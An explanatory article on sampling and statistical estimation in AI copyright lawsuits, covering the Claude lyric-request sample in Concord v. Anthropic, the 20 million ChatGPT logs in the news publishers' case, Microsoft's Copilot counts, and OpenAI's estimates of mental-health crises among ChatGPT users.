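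Errors of this kind can survive a second check by another model. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) used two models and sent uncertain cases to people, but warns that the models could both confidently reject the same relevant study, so that no person would check it. A check that uses a different method is more likely to catch such errors. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) screened 1,743 records with a fixed set of rules, then applied a separately designed procedure. The results differed for 250 records, and rereading those recovered three eligible studies, two of which are now among the more consequential in the review.

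Published recall figures may also be too high. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), examined 440 evaluations from 229 studies. In 99.8% of the evaluations, the researchers did not report setting the test data aside before adjusting the model's instructions, so they may have tuned the model to the same records they used to test it.

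Cochrane has begun a continuing evaluation called CESAR. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) compares it to a drug trial that tests several treatments against one control group. Researchers can add new tools or drop weak ones without restarting the evaluation.

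## How large a sample of Claude conversations a court ordered

Litigators and medical reviewers usually draw a sample to check a search they have already made. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the parties needed one to measure how often people asked the chatbot Claude for song lyrics. Random sampling suits this purpose, but the parties' proposed sample sizes still differed by a factor of more than 20.

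The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, on October 18, 2023, accusing it of copying the lyrics of about 500 songs, both to train Claude and in Claude's replies. Anthropic's main defense is fair use, a rule of American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Anthropic used the lyrics so that Claude could supply them on request, in competition with licensed lyric websites. That argument is stronger if many users asked for lyrics.

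### Keyword searches and a random sample

The evidence came from six months of Claude records, from September 2023 to March 2024, each pairing a user's prompt with Claude's output. The exact number of records is under seal, but Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, puts it in the hundreds of millions in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025).

The parties used keywords to search for the songs in the lawsuit. They agreed on searches for 183 songs with common words in their titles, such as "With You". For the other 317, the publishers wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics", while Anthropic wanted only those with the two within five words of each other. In the *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the limit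 at 20 words.

The publishers also wanted to know how people typically used Claude, which these searches could not show. Searching the whole dataset for that was burdensome and perhaps technically infeasible, so in the same order van Keulen told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample". The sample had to include records from before and after the lawsuit and keep every output with its prompt. She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample did not represent the six months.

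Chen pointed out that statisticians use "statistically significant" to describe the result of a test, not a sample. She took the judge to mean a representative sample large enough to estimate how common requests for lyrics were. The parties still had to decide how accurate the estimate should be.

### One million records or 24.5 million

Anthropic proposed sampling 1 million records, and the publishers proposed 24.5 million. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), both sides calculated their figures with a 95% confidence level and a prevalence of 0.006%, or 60 lyric requests per million records. They differed only on the relative margin of error, which Anthropic set at 25% and the publishers at 5%.

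Chen used a standard formula for very large datasets:

n = Z²(1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

- n is the number of records to draw.
- Z depends on the confidence level. For 95% it is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center.
- p is the expected prevalence, here 0.00006.
- E is the relative margin of error, so 0.25 means a quarter of the estimate in either direction.

The formula follows from the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. Multiplying the standard error by Z gives the ordinary margin of error, and dividing that by p gives the relative margin. Setting the relative margin equal to E and solving for n gives the formula.

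With p = 0.00006, it gives these sample sizes. The last column shows the 95% interval if the sample's rate is exactly 60 per million.

| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Expected lyric requests | Interval, per million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.02 million | 61 | 45 to 75 |
| 11.3% | 5.01 million | 301 | 53 to 67 |
| 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 | 57 to 63 |

Precision depends almost entirely on the expected number of lyric requests. For a rare event, 1 − p is so close to one that the formula reduces to

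E ≈ Z ÷ √(np)

where np is the expected number of hits. Five million records should contain about 300 lyric requests, and 1.96/√300 is 11.3%. If one record in a hundred were a lyric request, a sample of only 30,000 would contain just as many and be about as precise. Because of the square root, cutting the margin from 25% to 5% takes 25 times as many records.

The publishers' 24.5 million is about 4% less than the formula's 25.6 million. A finite-population correction probably explains the difference. When a sample takes up a noticeable part of a collection, fewer records remain uncertain, so the required size falls from n to n ÷ (1 + n/N), where N is the size of the collection. This gives 24.5 million if N is about 570 million, or between 540 and 590 million allowing for rounding. That range is consistent with Chen's "hundreds of millions", but confirming the explanation would require the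 sealed count.

### The order for five million

Statistical theory does not determine how precise an estimate a lawsuit needs. Chen called a 25% relative margin widely accepted for extremely rare events, while the publishers said it was at the outer edge of standard practice. At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' expert, Buchan, accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted 10% to 50%.

Both experts therefore accepted any margin from 10% to 25%, which corresponds to a sample of 6.4 million down to 1 million records. Van Keulen chose a margin of "approximately 11.3%" and ordered 5 million records in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 23, 2025). She probably chose the number of records first, since 5 million is a round number and 11.3% is the margin it gives. The order later came up in the dispute over ChatGPT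 conversations.

Van Keulen also struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25% margin, because Claude had put the wrong title and authors in a citation. She said the error had weakened the declaration's credibility. The cited article was real. Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, quotes its advice to keep the relative margin for rare events between 10% and 50%, since a smaller margin often requires an impractically large sample. The publishers' 5% margin was below that range.

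Anthropic's proposed sample of one million conversations would probably have been enough to settle the overall rate of lyric requests, because a court that considered 45 per million trivial would probably consider 75 trivial too. The publishers' better argument for a larger sample was that a single prevalence figure "vastly oversimplifies" the many kinds of prompts and outputs in the case.

If one lyric request in ten got past Claude's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text, a sample of 1 million records would contain about six such cases, with a relative margin of error of about 80%. A sample of 5 million would contain about 30 cases, with a margin of 36%, and one of 24.5 million about 147, with a margin of 16%. A sample can therefore be large enough to count lyric requests but too small to give a precise estimate of how Claude answered them.

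### Where the 0.006% came from

The prevalence in these calculations was a guess, because no pilot sample had measured it. Chen wrote that lyric requests were exceptionally rare, both in the records people had read while negotiating search terms and in those already produced. She suggested that the rate could easily be as low as 0.01%, then tried 0.006% as a still lower possibility. The publishers accepted 0.006% only for the sake of argument, but van Keulen adopted it as an agreed value.

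Chen reported that the required size "consistently converges around 1 million" under different assumptions, but the convergence comes from her choice of examples. These were 614,595 records for a prevalence of 0.01% and a margin of 25%, 960,304 for the same prevalence and a margin of 20%, and 1,024,365 for a prevalence of 0.006% and a margin of 25%. A prevalence of 0.006% with a margin of 20% requires 1.6 million records, and a prevalence of 0.001% with a margin of 25% requires 6.1 million.

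A wrong guess does not bias the estimate, because Anthropic draws the same random records whatever anyone assumed. Analysts calculate the rate and its interval from the lyric requests they find in those records. The guess affects only how precise the result is, as the table shows for a sample of 5 million.

| True prevalence | Expected lyric requests | Relative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 3,000 | 3.6% |
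| 0.006% | 300 | 11.3% |
| 0.0006% | 30 | 36% |
| 0.00006% | 3 | over 100% |

The formula doesn't work for the last row, because a margin above 100% would make the lower limit negative. If analysts found three requests, an exact calculation would put the expected number in such a sample between about 0.6 and 8.8.

Anthropic argued that the publishers' own claims implied a higher prevalence. The publishers had alleged in their amended complaint that "literally millions" of Claude records contained the term "lyric", yet they now treated lyric requests as very rare. If 2 million of 570 million records contained the word, that would be 0.35%, nearly 60 times the assumed prevalence. Many of those records could be harmless, though, such as a request for help with a birthday song.

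The keyword searches produced about 15,000 prompt-output pairs for the songs in the lawsuit, or 26 per million in a dataset of 570 million. Those songs are a tiny share of all songs, so requests for lyrics in general could well exceed 60 per million. This evidence is also weak, because the 15,000 may include false matches and the publishers' own tests.

The parties could have avoided guessing by fixing the number of hits instead of the number of records. Anthropic would have drawn records at random until reviewers had found 300 lyric requests, much as Dimm's direct method collects a set number of relevant documents. The relative margin would then have been about 11% at any low prevalence. But nobody would have known in advance how many records Anthropic had to produce, and the parties would have needed to agree during the sampling on what counted as a lyric request.

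### Half the sample from 15% of the days

Van Keulen ordered 5 million records, half from September 22 to October 18, 2023, and half from October 19, 2023, to March 22, 2024. The first period covers 27 days, ending on the day the lawsuit was filed, and the second covers 156. If traffic was steady, the first period held about 15% of the records, and each of them was nearly six times as likely to be sampled as a later record. The imbalance may have been greater, since Chen described Anthropic's user base as "rapidly evolving" over these months.

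Analysts therefore can't simply divide all the lyric requests in the sample by 5 million. They have to calculate a rate for each period and weight it by that period's share of the full dataset:

overall rate = (share before × rate before) + (share after × rate after)

Suppose the earlier half of the sample contains 200 lyric requests and the later half 100, or 80 and 40 per million. Pooling the halves gives 300 in 5 million, or 60 per million. Weighting them by 15% and 85% gives an overall rate of 12 + 34 = 46 per million. The pooled figure is therefore 30% too high, well outside the 11.3% margin. A larger sample with the same split would not reduce this error.

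The weighting also makes the overall estimate less precise. If both periods have the assumed prevalence, each half of the sample contains about 150 lyric requests. The later half has a relative margin of 16% and gets most of the weight in the overall rate. The overall margin is therefore about 14%, the same as for a sample of roughly 3.4 million records drawn evenly from the six months.

In return, the equal split makes it easier to compare the two periods. That comparison matters because the publishers say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). With 150 lyric requests in each half, a difference in the rate would have to be about a fifth to stand out from sampling error. A proportional sample of 5 million would have contained only about 44 requests from before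 the lawsuit, so the difference would have had to exceed a quarter.

The publishers first proposed drawing their whole sample from fixed days before and after the complaint. Chen objected that weekdays differ from weekends, that product updates or marketing could distort particular days, and that the publishers' agents might have been testing Claude around the time of the filing. The random draw within each period deals with most of these objections, but any tests by the publishers' agents remain in the data.

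Those tests could greatly affect a rate this low. By May 2025, the publishers had produced about 4,659 prompt-output pairs from their own investigation. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of them came from the first period and that this period held 15% of 570 million records. The sample would then include about 140 of them, nearly as many as the 150 lyric requests expected from everyone else. Some of the tests probably came later, so the real number should be lower.

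In October 2025, van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own pairs were in the sample, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) records a further dispute over whether the publishers had to disclose the same counts for the 15,000 keyword matches. With these counts, analysts can remove the publishers' tests before estimating how often ordinary users asked for lyrics. They should do this separately for each period, because the two halves carry different weights.

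### A founder's conversation

The publishers also argued that 1 million records were too few to capture events that were rare but central to the case. Their example was an Anthropic founder who had used Claude to look for the publishers' lyrics, a use Anthropic denied having designed it for. One such conversation could be stronger evidence of the company's intentions than thousands of requests from strangers.

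The publishers were right that Anthropic's sample would probably miss a particular record, but their own sample probably would too. A sample of 1 million from 570 million records has a one in 570 chance of including that record. The publishers' sample of 24.5 million would raise the chance to one in 23, or about 4%. Under the order, it is about 3% for a record from before the lawsuit and 0.5% for a later one. A conversation with several prompts has more chances of being sampled, but even with five, the publishers' sample would miss all of them about 80% of the time.

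Anthropic replied that a larger sample would bring diminishing returns. Chen wrote that the cost of analyzing it would far outweigh any benefit, and that statisticians consider needlessly large samples an unethical waste of resources. Anthropic's lawyers cited the proportionality rule and earlier cases in which courts had approved samples of 5% to 15% from populations of thousands. They argued that the sampled share should fall as the population grows.

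That argument is sound for estimating a rate. Going from 1 million records to 5 million cuts the relative margin by about 14 percentage points, while adding another 19.5 million cuts it by only about six. But the chance of including one particular conversation rises in direct proportion to the sample size. Each additional million records adds the same 0.18 percentage points, so the returns are very small but do not diminish.

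Van Keulen recognized that Claude's users had a privacy interest in their conversations, so the burden went beyond computing and staff time. She also thought it would be impractical, if not impossible, for Anthropic to review and redact every pair, so she let it mark them all as confidential. A sample of 24.5 million would have exposed many more people's conversations to the lawyers and would probably still have missed the founder's.

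The publishers cited the founder's conversation before Anthropic had produced the 5 million records, so they must have learned of it some other way. Searching the accounts of people whose intentions matter is a much better way to find this kind of evidence than sampling. Van Keulen's March order helped by requiring Anthropic to identify its own employees and agents in the records, while allowing it to replace other users' names with codes.

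### What the sample has shown so far

The public accounts of the case give no figure for how often users asked for lyrics. The October 2025 statement describes how both sides meant to use the 5 million records but does not include a rate. Nor do the summaries of the 2026 briefs on PayAuthors, a website that follows copyright cases against AI companies.

The publishers can argue that Anthropic infringed their copyrights without showing how often Claude reproduced their lyrics. In their March 2026 motion, they say their investigators got Claude to produce exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs now in the case, and that supplying copies to a copyright owner's investigator is enough for infringement. These tests do not show how often anyone else asked Claude for the lyrics. Anthropic says in its own motion that the publishers' agents prompted many of the disputed outputs, according to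 PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The rate matters more for fair use and for the guardrails. In its September 2026 reply, Anthropic cites an expert who calls the current guardrails "extremely effective" (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). A sample that ends in March 2024 cannot test that claim, because it draws only on conversations that predate the current guardrails. It can only show how well the earlier ones worked.

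On October 21, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee heard the main arguments on whether Anthropic's copying was fair use. She had not ruled by late that month. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At another hearing on October 30, she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

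Her question also affects the sample. Chen's calculation covered users seeking lyrics, but the publishers also object to altered lyrics and to new lyrics that Claude writes. Each category has its own prevalence, so the same 5 million records could give a precise rate for one and almost no information about another.

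## The search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for copied news

The news publishers suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have a sample of conversations four times as large as the one in the lyrics case. A rate of copying based on their sample has already been published, but it depends on what counts as a copy and on which conversations still existed when OpenAI drew the sample.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The publishers of the *Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and other papers later filed similar suits, as did Ziff Davis (whose sites include CNET), the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. A federal court in New York hears the cases together. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery. The publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats or closely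 summarizes them for users. OpenAI's main defense is fair use.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). The publishers say they asked for 120 million, from December 2022 through November 2024, and that OpenAI objected partly because every extra record added to its engineering costs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted (*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most 0.2% of them.

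As with the lyric requests, a rough estimate of the overall rate was probably enough. At the rate OpenAI's expert later reported, the relative margin of error is about 40% for 20 million conversations, 16% for 120 million and 5% for 1.4 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations with keywords and hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. It argued that the rest were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy.

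Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why its removal of identifying details and the court's existing confidentiality order would not protect users adequately. OpenAI had also relied on the sample-size calculation in *Concord v. Anthropic* but did not explain why she should ignore the later order in that case to hand over the whole sample. Wang declined to reconsider in December, observing that OpenAI would not have spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million if it had never intended to produce them.

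OpenAI (2025) then told Stein that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the proportionality Rule 26 requires. Stein upheld Wang's rulings on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the National Law Review, conversations without any copied text were relevant because they can show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' articles, which bears on fair use.

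The keyword plan also had a statistical weakness. OpenAI could have reported the number of hits in the 20 million conversations, but the publishers could not have checked what the keywords missed. A copied passage may not name the newspaper it came from. OpenAI's expert later reviewed 68 alleged copies and judged that the source would have been obvious to a user in 63 of them. A search for publishers' names might have missed some of the other five.

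### Twenty-four copies

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, filed on September 4, 2026, says that the company's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or one in about 833,000 conversations. At that rate, someone who started ten conversations a day would see one about every 228 years on average.

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. If a sample should contain μ events on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is

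e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

The lower end of the 95% interval is 15.4, the μ for which a count of 24 or more has a 2.5% chance. The upper end is 35.7, the μ for which a count of 24 or fewer has a 2.5% chance. For ten billion conversations, which is 500 times the sample, the interval is about 7,700 to 17,900.

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in 20 million conversations | 15.4 | 24 | 35.7 |
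| Copies per million | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Copies in ten billion conversations | 7,700 | 12,000 | 17,900 |

The same estimate therefore lets OpenAI's lawyers call copying vanishingly rare and the publishers' lawyers say that ChatGPT has copied their articles thousands of times. Ten billion conversations is only a round number, and the number of copies would be several times larger for all the tens of billions that OpenAI has handled.

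The legal question determines which description matters more. OpenAI argues that under the fair use test, the publishers need to show a meaningful or significant effect on the market for their work. Twelve thousand short passages scattered across ten billion conversations would probably not divert many readers. The total matters more if a publisher wants to sue over individual answers, since each one could be a separate infringement.

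A sample of this size is also weak evidence about the worst cases. The longest verbatim passages OpenAI mentions in its brief ran to 29 and 43 words. Even if the 20 million conversations contained nothing longer, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1,500 longer copies in ten billion conversations. If ChatGPT had reproduced 100 entire articles in those ten billion, the sample would have had only about an 18% chance of including any of them.

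Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. By the rule of three, prompts like his could still produce copied text for up to 0.42% of articles, or about 46,000 of the 10.8 million in the case. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of each. These tests are better than a sample of conversations for finding what a model can reproduce, but they do not measure how often users receive copied text.

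### What counts as a copy

OpenAI also reports rates from the publishers' experts. The last column of the table shows how many copies each rate would imply if the expert had searched the same 20 million conversations.

| Expert for | Reported rate | Implied copies in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
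| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of 60. The number of copies found must be a whole number, so the figure of 0.4 means that at least some of the experts must have searched a larger set. Each publisher's expert also presumably looked only for that publisher's articles, and the Times alone has about six million in the case. The Intercept's low rate is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's expert counted too generously.

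The near agreement between OpenAI and the Times supports the figure of about one in a million, at least for verbatim copying. But the public version of OpenAI's brief does not give the minimum number of matching words its expert required. If the longest match in any of the searches was 43 words, a minimum of 50 would have reduced every count to zero.

A shorter minimum match length catches more copying but also more coincidences. With a minimum of 16 consecutive words, a 20-word quotation from a mayor counts as a match even if six newspapers printed it. The same test misses a 60-word paragraph in which ChatGPT changed every tenth word, because the longest run of unchanged words is nine, even though a reader would call the paragraph copied.

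Close summaries are harder still to classify. The publishers' complaint covers them, but a search for verbatim text misses them. OpenAI argues that the search should exclude them because nobody owns the facts in an article, and it cites an earlier ruling in which Stein rejected a claim based on summaries of facts. How to define copying is therefore partly a legal question, which more data cannot settle.

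The two sides disagree much more about the number of copies in the training data. OpenAI says the publishers' experts believe it trained on 6.3 million of the articles, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that compared the September briefs. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on training copies that contain 80% of an article's three-word sequences and also share a run of 16 words with it. They remove quoted material before comparing.

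That rule suits whole articles in a training set, but it would find almost nothing in ChatGPT's answers. A 43-word passage copied from a 1,000-word article would pass the 16-word test, but it contains only 41 three-word sequences, about 4% of those in the article, so it would fail the 80% test.

The rate also depends on which conversations are included in the denominator. Most people do not use ChatGPT to read the news. If one conversation in a hundred concerned a news story, and all 24 copies came from those, the rate among them would be 24 in 200,000, or 0.012%, which is 100 times the rate across all 20 million conversations.

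### Microsoft's 8.2 million Copilot conversations

Microsoft, which faces many of the same claims, produced conversations from its chatbot, Copilot. In *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, Abu-Fadel (2026) gives three counts from a set of 8.2 million conversations.

| Compared with | What counted as a match | Matches | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
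| News articles that Copilot consulted for its answers | At least 16 words in common | 59,545 | 7,262 |
| Articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting | "Substantial overlap" | 51 | 6.2 |
| 212 books | At least 30 matching words | 24 | 2.9 |

The first count is about 2,500 times the last. The longer minimum explains some of this, but the texts also differ. When Copilot answers a question about the news, its input may include the article, but it would usually have to reproduce a book from what it learned in training.

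These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's, and 24 appears in both by coincidence. Microsoft says its conversations were chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites, so they were not a random sample. Most Copilot conversations probably never mention those sites. If so, applying the sample's 0.73% rate to all of Copilot's traffic would greatly overstate the number of conversations with a news match.

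Microsoft argues that the selection strengthens its case, because copied text should be more common in these conversations than elsewhere. That is reasonable for news, although the set leaves out any answer that copied an article without a mention of the site. The argument is weak for books, because a conversation about the Times website is not an especially likely place to find a passage from a novel. The low count for books may therefore reflect the selection more than Copilot's behavior.

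### The publishers' accusations

The sampling frame for OpenAI's 20 million conversations excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and those of ChatGPT Enterprise customers, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes.

On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve logs it would otherwise delete. They also say it destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. They further accuse it of compressing tens of billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. Compression damages a sample less than deletion does, because OpenAI can still draw a compressed conversation at random and unpack it.

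According to the motion, deletions removed more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample before OpenAI produced them, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together that is at least 1.7 million conversations, or about 9% of the sample, though elsewhere the motion gives the total as more than two million. The publishers say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages to answer a question.

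The publishers also complain about redactions. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers say it still hides some of their names and web addresses.

Redactions can lower a count of copied passages even if every conversation is present. Names are common in news articles, and if software masks a one-word name in the middle of a 29-word copied passage, two runs of 14 words remain, neither of which reaches a 16-word minimum. OpenAI could have measured the effect by adding known copied passages to test conversations, redacting them in the same way and counting how many its search still found.

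The most serious accusation is that the sampling may have been unnecessary. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, said under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say he later admitted that an internal project called Giraffe had already built such tools. They allege that by June 2023 the project had also gathered 78 million de-identified conversations, and that a further set held 10 million. OpenAI had told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different but closely related question.

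If OpenAI could have searched each month's conversations before deleting them, it could have counted every exact match instead of estimating the total from 24 matches. But a tool that works on 78 million prepared conversations might not work on tens of billions of compressed ones, so the accusation does not show that a full search was practical.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying, and to instruct the jury accordingly. The reported rates alone would not support such a finding. The publishers argue that OpenAI should not benefit from gaps it created in the evidence.

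### OpenAI's reply and the court's response

OpenAI answered in mid-August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the disputed conduct routine in a heavily contested case. On its website, OpenAI defends deletion on privacy grounds, saying many of the chats belonged to people who had chosen to delete them and had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

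Wang had already ordered OpenAI on March 9, 2026, to produce 88 million conversations that predate a filter for blocking copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as recently discovered. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the set of 78 million had been available for them to inspect since April 2025, on a machine that held training data. The publishers reply that this makes no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing the set's production.

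PPC Land reports that the July motion was still pending on September 4, and that the publishers were holding back their claims about ChatGPT's answers until the court ruled on the motion. OpenAI's list of developments in the case runs to October 30 and includes no decision. In an October 23 brief, OpenAI again relied on the 24 copies, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

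### What the older conversations add

The 88 million conversations could show whether the filter explains the low rate. If ChatGPT copied articles much more often before OpenAI introduced the filter, a two-year average would hide the difference.

The evidence so far does not suggest a large one. The 68 alleged copies that OpenAI's expert reviewed came from 108 million conversations, probably the original 20 million plus the 88 million. That is about 0.6 per million, roughly half the rate in the 20 million alone. The comparison is rough because the 68 were identified by several experts, who may have searched for different articles and used different definitions.

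One of the publishers' claims concerns articles that ChatGPT copied when looking up web pages. According to the News Plaintiffs, none of the 88 million older conversations involved looking up web pages, so they cannot contain this kind of copying. Counting them together with the 20 million would make it look more than five times rarer than it is in the 20 million alone.

### Why a larger sample does not repair the frame

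Deletion biases an estimate of the rate of copying only if conversations with copied text are more or less likely to be deleted than others. If OpenAI and its users had deleted half of all conversations without regard to their content, the rest would have the same rate of copying, and a random sample of them would still give an unbiased estimate.

Let m be the share of conversations that are missing, and let R be the rate of copying in the missing ones divided by the rate in the rest. Then

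true rate = observed rate × (1 − m + mR)

If R is one, the true and observed rates are equal, however many conversations are missing. The same formula can be used to test how much the replaced conversations matter. Suppose OpenAI replaced a tenth of the sample, as the publishers allege. The original selection would contain twice as many copies as the final sample only if the removed conversations had 11 times the rate of the rest. That is possible if they were mostly of an unusual kind, but removal would have to be very strongly related to copying.

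The wider deletions could matter more because they may involve a larger share of conversations, though that share is hidden in the public version of the motion. For example, suppose 16,000 of ten billion conversations contain copied articles, and users delete 40% of those and 20% of the rest. About eight billion conversations remain, of which 9,600 contain copies, so the observed rate is 1.2 per million instead of 1.6. The table shows what researchers would conclude about the original ten billion if they ignored the deletions.

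| Remaining conversations searched | Copies found | Estimate for ten billion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 24 | 12,000 | 7,700 to 17,900 |
| 200 million | 240 | 12,000 | 10,500 to 13,600 |
| All eight billion | 9,600 | 12,000 | No sampling error |

The true total is 16,000. The smallest sample's interval is wide enough to include that total, but a sample ten times as large has a narrower interval that excludes it. Searching every surviving conversation removes all sampling error, but the count is still 4,000 too low. A larger sample improves the estimate of the rate among surviving conversations but provides no information about those that did not survive.

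Nobody has shown publicly whether there is a bias in OpenAI's case, or in which direction. People who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might prefer temporary chats, which would make copying look rarer than it is. But people who receive a useful article might be more likely to keep the conversation, which would make copying look more common than it is.

The direct way to find out whether deleted conversations contain more copying is to sample them before they disappear for good. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for about 30 days, and the News Plaintiffs say it searched some of these in a court-ordered investigation of the deletions. The public version of their motion blacks out the results. The comparison also needs a large sample. If deleted conversations had twice the rate of copying, 20 million of them would contain about 48 copies, against about 24 in 20 million retained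 ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With one million of each, the counts would be about two and one, too few to tell the rates apart.

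## OpenAI's counts of mental health emergencies in ChatGPT

A program can find copied text by comparing words, but it cannot find suicidal users that way, because someone in danger may never use the word "suicide" and a student writing about *Hamlet* may use it a dozen times. OpenAI instead counts these users with software that classifies conversations by meaning, and this software makes mistakes. If the conversations it looks for are rare, its mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases, even when it checks every conversation and there is no sampling error.

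### The October 2025 estimates

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a mental health crisis in ChatGPT each week. The table applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users. Çelebi (2025) reports in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that the true number of weekly users was somewhat higher.

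| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show several signs. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. None of the figures shows whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress.

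OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining each kind of conversation, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. Its system flags conversations that seem to fit. OpenAI does not give the system's error rates, the number of conversations it examined or a margin of error. It also does not say whether it corrected the percentages for the system's mistakes.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. It explains in a footnote that a system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One in 10,000 is also the share of messages OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania.

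In the publication's one measure of human agreement, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's answers and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each rejected a fifth at random would agree 68% of the time. The measure doesn't cover how often clinicians would agree that a user was in crisis, which the counts depend on.

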